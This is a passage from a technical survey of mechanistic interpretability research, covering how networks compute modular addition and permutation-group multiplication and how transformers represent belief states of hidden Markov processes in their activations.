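$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

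For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply these two quantities by cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) and add the results:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these terms over the five frequencies:

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

If *c* is right, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the logit is as high as it can be. Here are the terms for 60 + 70, comparing the right answer with one of the wrong ones:

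| Frequency | *c* = 17 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Sum with equal weights | 5 | 1.395 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, because they differ by 8, and 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the full circle of 113. Frequencies 35 and 52 separate them easily. The network needs several frequencies because each barely separates a different set of pairs.

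### Tests in the Fourier basis

With enough waves, a Fourier sum can fit anything, so the evidence depends on how few the network needs. Over all inputs and candidate answers there are about 1.4 million logits, and the formula above, with only five adjustable weights, explains 95% of their variance. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network:

- They used the formula's values in place of the real logits. The loss on unseen pairs (a measure of error) fell from 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.
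- They removed one frequency at a time from the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, and removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%.
- They reduced the neurons' activations to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, it rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would score 4.73.
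- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Substituting the formulas for these neurons raised the loss by only 3%.

The formula outperforms the network it explains, probably because the network still contains some noise that the formula leaves out.

The explanation also gave the researchers something new to measure during training. They removed the five frequencies from the logits of earlier versions of the network. At first this made little difference on the training pairs, so the network must have memorised them without using those frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies worsened performance on these pairs more and more, because the network was gradually switching to trigonometry, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks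 the weights, removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and used this account to predict two further effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised stops doing so when trained further on less data, and in semi-grokking the late jump is only partial. Experiments confirmed both predictions. But Nanda and colleagues could only tell which frequencies to track from the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

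### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks solve modular addition differently. In their account, a network with ordinary attention adds angles, as above, and they named this the clock. A network whose attention is uniform adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which they named the pizza:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

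The angle still depends on *a* + *b*. A clock's output has the same length for every pair, but here the length depends on *a* − *b* and is nearly zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle.

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, dispute that these are separate algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. In both kinds of network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled the disc that vector addition produces. This was true even of a clock network from Zhong and colleagues' own collection. Statistics from 703 trained networks differed only slightly, though detectably, between the two designs. A network that received the two inputs side by side learned a torus instead, and the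 disc is a flattened version of that torus.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm more abstractly, by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. Since 113 is prime, it has no such divisors, but a neuron can narrow the possibilities in a similar way. At frequency 14, the numbers 9, 17, 25 and 33 are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron can respond to the whole neighbourhood. Other frequencies have other neighbourhoods, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

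McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, six random frequencies have a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. That is close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The description covers clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer perceptrons because it doesn't specify how the weights carry out the computation. McCracken and colleagues don't know why one-hidden-layer networks without a trainable lookup table use every possible frequency instead of a handful.

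### Groups, cosets and representations

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of a row of objects also form a group, where *xy* means doing *y* first and then *x*. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The group of permutations of three objects, S3, has 6 members, and the group for five objects, S5, has 120.

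A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S3, the two permutations that don't move the object in place 3 form a subgroup. One does nothing, and the other swaps the objects in places 1 and 2. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation is applied second, all members of the coset send the object in place 3 to the same place. If it is applied first, they all move the object from the same starting place into place 3. Either way, S3 splits into three cosets of two permutations each.

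A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining members:

$$\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$$

The six permutations in S3 can be pictured as rearranging the numbered corners of an equilateral triangle centred at the origin. Each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so it has a 2×2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't break into smaller ones, because no line through the origin stays in place under all six matrices. S3 has two other irreducible representations, both with 1×1 matrices. One assigns 1 to every permutation. The other, the sign representation, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

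The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the matrices that represent the triangle's symmetries, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three reflections and −1 for each of the two other rotations. A candidate answer *c* to *xy* is right exactly when *xy* followed by undoing *c* changes nothing, so the right *c* gives the largest trace for ρ(*xyc*<sup>−1</sup>).

### Two accounts of one network

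*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use this method, an idea that came from mathematics. In the proposed algorithm, the first layer looks up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), the neurons multiply them, and the output weights compute the trace for every candidate answer. For addition modulo 113, the matrix for a number *a* is a rotation by the angle *wa*, and the trace for a candidate *c* is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found by measurement is therefore a special case of this one.

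Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained to combine permutations in S5. They found two irreducible representations in it, the sign representation and the "standard" one, which has 4×4 matrices:

- The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part of the logits cut the loss by 70%.
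- The lookup tables could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix.
- Seven neurons dealt only with the sign and 119 only with the standard representation. The other two never fired.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponds to the standard ρ(*xy*) raised the loss from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depend on only one input made no difference.

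Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results. Which representations a network used varied between training runs, even with the same data and design. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of circuits for this task, but that studying one network isn't enough to fully understand another.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same design but started by "staring at the weights and activations". A histogram of one neuron's inputs showed only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to check each against every neuron. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on permutations of six objects, almost every neuron matched the cosets of some subgroup.

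Consider a neuron that tests whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. First *y* moves the object from place 5 to some other place (or leaves it there). Then *x* takes the object for place 1 from somewhere. The test succeeds if these are the same place. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron adds one number for *x* and one for *y*:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
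| *x* takes the object for place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| *y* moves the object from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so it fires for only some of the mismatches, and a second neuron with the opposite signs is needed to fire for the rest. When a neuron fires, the output weights give higher scores to the permutations that don't make that move. S5 has 25 such tests, and together their results identify every permutation.

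If the neurons work this way, discarding negative sums makes the network perform worse. Stander and colleagues therefore changed every neuron to output the absolute value of its sum, which would ruin most networks. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Reversing the sign of the numbers for *x* alone reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both sets changed nothing, as the matching test predicts.

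### What each account explained

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account just as well. For the triangle, the identity keeps three corners in place, a reflection keeps one, and the other rotations keep none. Subtracting 1 from each count gives the traces, 2, 0 and −1. The standard matrices of S5 follow the same rule, so the trace for a candidate *c* is one less than the number of objects that *c* and *xy* move to the same place. A network could get this score by multiplying matrices or by counting shared cosets, and its logits would look the same either way.

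Other observations do distinguish the two accounts:

| Observation | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the traces | Expected | Expected |
| Each neuron uses one irreducible representation | Expected | Partly explained |
| Each neuron's inputs are constant on cosets | Unexplained | Expected |
| Absolute values lower the loss | Unexplained | Expected |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Unexplained | Expected |

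The coset account only partly explains the second row. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreducible representations, but the neurons didn't mix them.

The two teams also disagreed about what was in the network. Chughtai and colleagues had used a change of basis to recover the 4×4 matrices almost exactly from the neurons. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign. Both reports could be accurate, because a linear map can assemble the matrices from coset memberships. Each entry of a standard matrix is a weighted sum of these memberships, such as whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Similarly, a powerful probe could compute Othello-GPT's board from the moves.

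Neither account was complete. Chughtai and colleagues treated the multiplication inside the neurons as a black box. In the coset account, the two numbers must cancel for matching places, but many choices of numbers do that, and some would produce a poor network.

### Vectors that a representation permutes

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the missing structure by looking at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the Alpaca study.) For the triangle, the six matrices permute the three arrows from the centre to the corners. In the standard representation of S5, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

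Every neuron in such a circuit belongs to a pair of these vectors, *b* and *b′*, and there is a neuron for every pair. Up to scaling, its weights for the inputs *x* and *y* and for a candidate answer *z* are

$$\text{left}(x) = b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a,\qquad \text{right}(y) = -a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b',\qquad \text{out}(z) = -b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'$$

where *a* is one fixed vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. Adding the two input weights and rearranging gives

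$$a\cdot\left(\rho(x)^{-1}b - \rho(y)b'\right)$$

For the triangle, the first vector in the brackets is the corner that *x* moves to *b*, and the second is the corner to which *y* moves *b′*. If the two corners are the same, the sum is zero. This is Stander and colleagues' matching test. Each input weight has only three possible values, one per corner, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of entries from a single irreducible matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues also prove that input weights with both properties must have this form.

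A circuit for S3 is small enough to work out by hand. In one example, the arrows have length 1, so two different arrows have a dot product of −1/2, and *a* has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three arrows. The nine neurons together then give the right answer a score of 2, two of the wrong answers 0.5 each, and the other three −1 each. The neurons whose two corners match would count most heavily against the right answer, but they output zero. Every pair of inputs produces the same six scores, because changing *x* or *y* only changes which neuron handles which pair of corners.

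This also accounts for a result that Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain. Networks learned one of S5's two irreducible representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other. For the more common one, the smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has 5 members, so a circuit needs 25 neurons. For the rarer one, the smallest set has 10, so a circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons.

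### From explanation to guarantee

Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with interventions modelled on causal abstraction. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true and got similar results, so passing the tests had been weak evidence for the account. They wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they used compact proofs, a method from Gross and colleagues (2024).

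The test is a program called the verifier. It receives the network's weights and a description of what each neuron is supposed to do, and it returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the description is wrong, so the verifier can't assume that any part of it is true. A verifier could meet this requirement by always returning 0%, or by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee a high accuracy with less computation than running every pair.

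Wu and colleagues' verifier has four steps:

1. Use the description to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network. By symmetry the lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate from the weights the most that the real network's logits could reduce that lead, for each pair of inputs.
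4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

If the ideal lead is 5 and the real network could reduce it by at most 3 on some input, the real network is right on that input. If it could reduce it by 6, the verifier has to assume that the network might be wrong, even if it is in fact right. (An estimate of accuracy without a guarantee wouldn't have to assume the worst.)

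Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting points. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its speed advantage should increase with the size of the group, because its running time grows with the square of the number of members, while the exhaustive test's grows with the cube. A verifier built from the coset account alone could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier representation account either.

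### The networks it didn't cover

The guarantees were close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues looked into the failures and found that many of these networks really were different. In some, the vector *a* varied from neuron to neuron, so the symmetry argument no longer worked. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, as if training had got stuck at an inferior solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that those networks approximate the full sum the way numerical integration approximates an area from a limited number of points.

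All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, with neurons that used single irreducible representations and were constant on cosets. A researcher who checked only for those properties would have concluded that all 100 were explained, but the failed guarantees showed that about half were not.

A failed guarantee is still hard to interpret. Of the 55 networks with neither known defect, at least 10 did not reach 95%. The fault could lie in the explanation or in the verifier, since a person has to translate the explanation into a verifier and may make the worst case too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own coset verifier, noting that the coset account explains part of what the networks do even though it scores 0%.

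### Why training finds representations

None of these studies explains why training arrives at irreducible representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, under certain assumptions, training drives every neuron to a single irreducible representation (along with its complex conjugate, if different). This happens with probability 1 from a random start.

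The mechanism is easiest to see for modular addition. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output, and each is initially a random mixture of all frequencies. Let *u*, *v* and *s* be the strengths of frequency *k* in the three sets. Once their phases line up, the first changes at a rate

$$\frac{du_k}{dt} \propto v_k s_k - E\,u_k$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. The factor *E* is the same for all frequencies and keeps the total length of the weights constant. A frequency that starts out twice as strong as another in all three sets gets four times the push, so its lead grows and the others die away. Each neuron's frequency is therefore an accident of its starting weights, which fits the variation that Chughtai and colleagues saw between training runs.

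The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each neuron squares its input, where the networks above replace negative values with zero.
- The network trains on every pair of inputs. There are no unseen pairs, so the theorem doesn't cover grokking.
- Training has two stages. In the first, each set of weights keeps a fixed length and only its direction changes. In the second, the directions stay fixed and a single scale factor grows.
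- The logits start out very small, which allows a simpler formula to stand in for the loss. He and colleagues prove that the simplified training stays close to the real thing for a limited time, whereas the theorem describes where the simplified training ends up eventually.

He and colleagues prove that a wide enough network of such neurons gives the right answers if the group is Abelian, meaning that order doesn't matter, as in addition. The neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, and apart from a constant the logits approach 2 for the right answer and 1 for each input combined with itself. For 60 + 70, the right answer, 17, gets 2, while 7 (from 60 + 60) and 27 (from 70 + 70) get 1. For groups like S5, the proof that the loss goes to zero assumes that the right answer already has the highest logit. Experiments support this assumption, but He and colleagues have not proved it.

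For matrix representations, the theorem also implies that each set of weights ends up as simple as possible, needing just two vectors however large the matrices are, and that the vectors must match across the three sets. The neurons that Wu and colleagues found by inspection fit this pattern exactly. Their three sets of weights use the pairs *a* and *b*, *a* and *b′*, and *b* and *b′*. But the theorem allows *b* and *b′* to be any vectors and treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't explain why the trained networks use vectors that the representation permutes, or how 25 neurons come to share one *a*, with the pairs of *b* and *b′* divided among them.

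It also does not settle which representations the networks learn. In He and colleagues' experiments with permutations of four objects, neurons more often learned representations with larger matrices, because these start with a larger share of the random weights. In Chughtai and colleagues' networks for S5, the 1×1 sign representation and the 4×4 standard representation were the most common, and the largest representation, with 6×6 matrices, never appeared in 50 runs. Those networks had only 128 neurons, so the number of neurons that a complete circuit needs may have mattered more than the initial share of the weights.

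## Hidden Markov data: predicting a network's internal geometry from theory

In the studies of modular addition and permutations, researchers mostly used mathematics to explain patterns in networks they had already trained. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first used the process that generated the training data to derive a shape that should appear in a transformer's activations, and then looked for it. In one case the predicted shape was a fractal, which would be hard to find by accident.

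The theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that began by studying the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Its central question is how much information about the past a predictor has to keep.

### Predicting a process with hidden states

A hidden Markov process has a set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

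One small example has three states and repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. From S0 it always emits 0 and moves to S1, and from S1 it always emits 1 and moves to SR. From SR it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

Someone who starts watching partway through can't tell which state the process is in, even if they know all these rules. The best they can do is to hold a probability for each state and revise the probabilities after every token. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state. If the current one is the row vector η and the next token is *x*, Bayes' rule gives

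$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *T*<sup>(x)</sup> is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so the new probabilities sum to one. For the example, with the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

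Suppose the observer starts with no information, at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and sees a 1 and then a 0:

1. After the 1, the numerator is (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, so the belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). The 1 was either the fixed 1, in which case the process is now in SR, or a random bit, in which case it is in S0. The first is twice as likely.
2. After the 0, the numerator is (1/3, 1/3, 0), which sums to 2/3, so the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

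If the same tokens arrive in the other order, 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the process is in SR. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The difference appears in the token after next, which must be 0 if the observer saw 0, 1 but is 0 only a quarter of the time if the observer saw 1, 0. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

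### A fractal in the residual stream

With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The process above can produce only seven such points. Shai and colleagues' main test used Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

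No sequence of tokens shows for certain which state Mess3 is in. A first A raises the probability of the matching state from a third to 85%, a second raises it to 97%, and a B then lowers it again. Each token's update maps the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. Applying the three updates repeatedly produces copies within copies, so the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal.

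Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would contain a linear image of this set. If *a* is the residual stream after some sequence and *b* is the correct belief, then for one fixed matrix *W* and vector *c*,

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The theory supports only part of this prediction. It implies that a good predictor must keep the beliefs distinct, but not that it must store them linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts one of the other processes they studied without storing the beliefs linearly.

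Their network had four layers with one attention head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. After training, they ran every possible sequence through it and fitted *W* and *c* by ordinary linear regression, which amounts to training a linear probe whose targets are probabilities. A plane in the last layer's residual stream reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data, the error on the rest was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce the fractal from arbitrary activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved.

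Shuffling doesn't show how much a network has learned. As with Othello-GPT, that takes an untrained network for comparison. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, made this comparison on three other processes with four hidden states and six tokens. They differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. All the trained networks predicted almost as well as Bayes' rule allows, and on the easiest process a linear probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the correct beliefs. X then fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained transformer and to a plain list of the last four tokens. The table gives the average divergence from the correct belief, where 0 is a perfect match:

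| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

For these processes, accurate decoding is no evidence that training produced the representation. The evidence for Mess3 is better because the error fell during training and a detailed fractal is harder to match than a rough average.

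### Beliefs beyond the next token

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that kept only those probabilities would also pass the test. To distinguish representing beliefs from representing only next-token probabilities, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. An observer of this process can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

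They measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the transformer's representation. The distances between the correct beliefs predicted these distances well (*R*² = 0.95), while the distances between the next-token probabilities predicted them poorly (*R*² = 0.31). Some of the agreement with the beliefs comes from the regression, which picks the directions that match them best. Still, the regression could not have separated those belief states if the activations had held only next-token probabilities.

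Shai and colleagues did not find the whole geometry in any single layer, only in the activations of all the layers joined into one long vector. The fit to the last layer alone was poor. They had reason to expect this, since the last layer has to supply only the next-token probabilities and can discard everything else. But a longer vector gives the regression more numbers to work with, so this result is weaker than the one for Mess3.

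### Does the network use the beliefs?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses what they decoded. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, later did so on the same trained Mess3 network. They edited its activations so that a probe would read a different belief, then compared the network's output with the next-token probabilities that the new belief implies. They tried three ways of finding the directions to edit:

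| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe found directions that had almost no effect on the output. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, decoded the beliefs much less accurately, but its directions mostly steered the output correctly.

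The reason is in the weight that regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

λ is the size of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary, with a variance and covariance of 10<sup>−8</sup>, gets a weight of 1, the same as a direction where both are 1. If λ/*n* is 0.01, the first weight drops to about 10<sup>−6</sup> and the second only to 0.99. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance received 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

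The sharpest fractal picture came from directions that have no effect on the network's output, so a sharp picture doesn't show that the network uses those directions. The two methods that could steer the network gave visibly distorted triangles. The network still represents the belief in a form that affects its output, and the directions from ridge regression lay fairly close to those from distributed alignment search, which searches for causal effects directly. Emneby and colleagues got a similar result when they decoded people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B. Edits along the ordinary probe's direction were no better than no edit.

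The Mess3 edits were made at the end of the network, where only the next-token probabilities remain to be computed. They show that the output depends on the represented belief, but not that the network uses a belief to keep track of longer futures. Repeating the edits in the middle layers of the network trained on random bits would test that.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, and each update starts from the last one. A transformer's attention heads process all the positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer of attention could do instead. A head can add up a contribution from each earlier token, but it can't make one token's contribution depend on the others. The natural approximation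 is to start from the probabilities before any tokens and add the correction that each token would justify by itself:

$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\Big]$$

Here *S<sub>d</sub>* is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and *z<sub>s</sub>* is the token at position *s*. Older tokens count for less because the process may have changed state since. If Mess3 moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at each step.

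In the version of Mess3 with *x* = 0.15, the matching token appears 60% of the time. One A raises the probability of its state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.147. For two As in a row, the sum is 0.747, while Bayes' rule gives 0.735. The approximation is worse for a long run of As, where the sum approaches 0.926 and Bayes' rule settles at 0.818.

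Piotrowski and colleagues checked the approximation on one-layer transformers. Attention depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the predicted rate. The vectors the head moved between positions pointed in three directions, one for each token, like the corners of the triangle. Just after attention, the residual stream held a fractal that matched the approximate formula rather than Bayes' rule. The MLP then reshaped it to match Bayes' rule.

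Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay in trained networks before they linked it to the formula, so the work was only partly led by theory. The formula also implies that a token's influence changes sign at every step if *x* is more than a third, because 1 − 3*x* is then negative. In that case, the process leaves its state so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern, but two heads writing in opposite directions can. In the experiments, a transformer with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

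This accounts for the weights only in the attention of one-layer networks trained on one family of processes. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for what the MLP does. The approximate formula matches the networks less closely when the matching token appears less than 20% or more than 60% of the time.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (December 2025) reports that attention patterns settle early in training, while the vectors that attention moves keep representing the probabilities more precisely. Its companion, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (December 2025), reports errors in tracking hidden Markov processes of 0.049 bits for transformers, 0.031 for Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and 0.416 for LSTMs (an older one). It attributes the LSTM's failure to its inability to select positions based on their content. But such selection can't be essential for every hidden Markov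 process, since attention in the Mess3 networks nearly ignored content.

### Processes with several parts

A full list of probabilities soon becomes too long for a network to store. Shai and colleagues point out that in a board game the position corresponds to the belief state, and any realistic game has far more positions than a residual stream has dimensions. A network could save space by tracking each part of the world separately. Othello-GPT, which represents each of the board's 64 squares separately, looks like an example.

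In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this on five independent processes. Each token encoded one output from every process, which gave 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so the theory predicts that a joint representation of all their combinations varies in 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need two dimensions per process, or 10 in total.

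Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. After training it took 11, compared with predictions of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. A wider network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint version, gave similar results. The researchers also varied one process at a time and found that each mostly had its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others.

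They then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are noise, but evidence that one part of a token is genuine is evidence that the rest is too. Beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded again when there was a lot of noise, recovering the lost accuracy, but stayed small when there was only a little. This suggests that training favours storing the beliefs separately, at least at first, even when that makes predictions worse.

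Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, mixed data from several generators. They used linear regression to recover a set of cones from the activations, one per generator. Each cone grows or shrinks with the evidence the context gives for its generator.

### Language models and natural text

The theory covers any text in principle. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov process can represent any source of token sequences if it is allowed to have infinitely many states and to change over time. But nobody knows the process behind natural text, so nobody can calculate the beliefs to compare with a model's activations.

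Some researchers get around this by supplying the hidden process themselves. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes giving hidden Markov sequences to existing language models. A linear probe could decode the correct belief, and patching the directions it found steered the output. This shows that models trained on ordinary text can track such beliefs when the input requires it. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the experimenters used sparse autoencoder directions to make one model's text depend on a hidden variable with eight states, then trained a second model on that text. The second model's activations linearly encoded a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. The probe fitted the belief poorly in a control model, although it could still predict the current state better than chance.

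Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs that nobody had deliberately built into the training data. He grouped the features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and found 13 candidate groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Several features can fill a triangle without representing a mixture of possibilities, so he checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed for points near the corners, in the interior, or both. None of three randomly assembled groups passed.

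An intervention also supported only one of the five candidates. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the first, second and third person, and pushing activations toward a corner produced the expected kind of text with a score of 0.419. But one of the random groups scored 0.358, and the candidate's predictive advantage disappeared in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports curved surfaces of beliefs in language models, but only for numerical tasks.

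### An argument for a theory of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite Shai and colleagues' 2024 result as an especially clear example of the link between the structure of the data and what a network learns. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict averages and other coarse quantities, not every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks with exact mathematical solutions, laws relating a model's error to its size, and rules for choosing training settings on a small model so that they still work on a large one.

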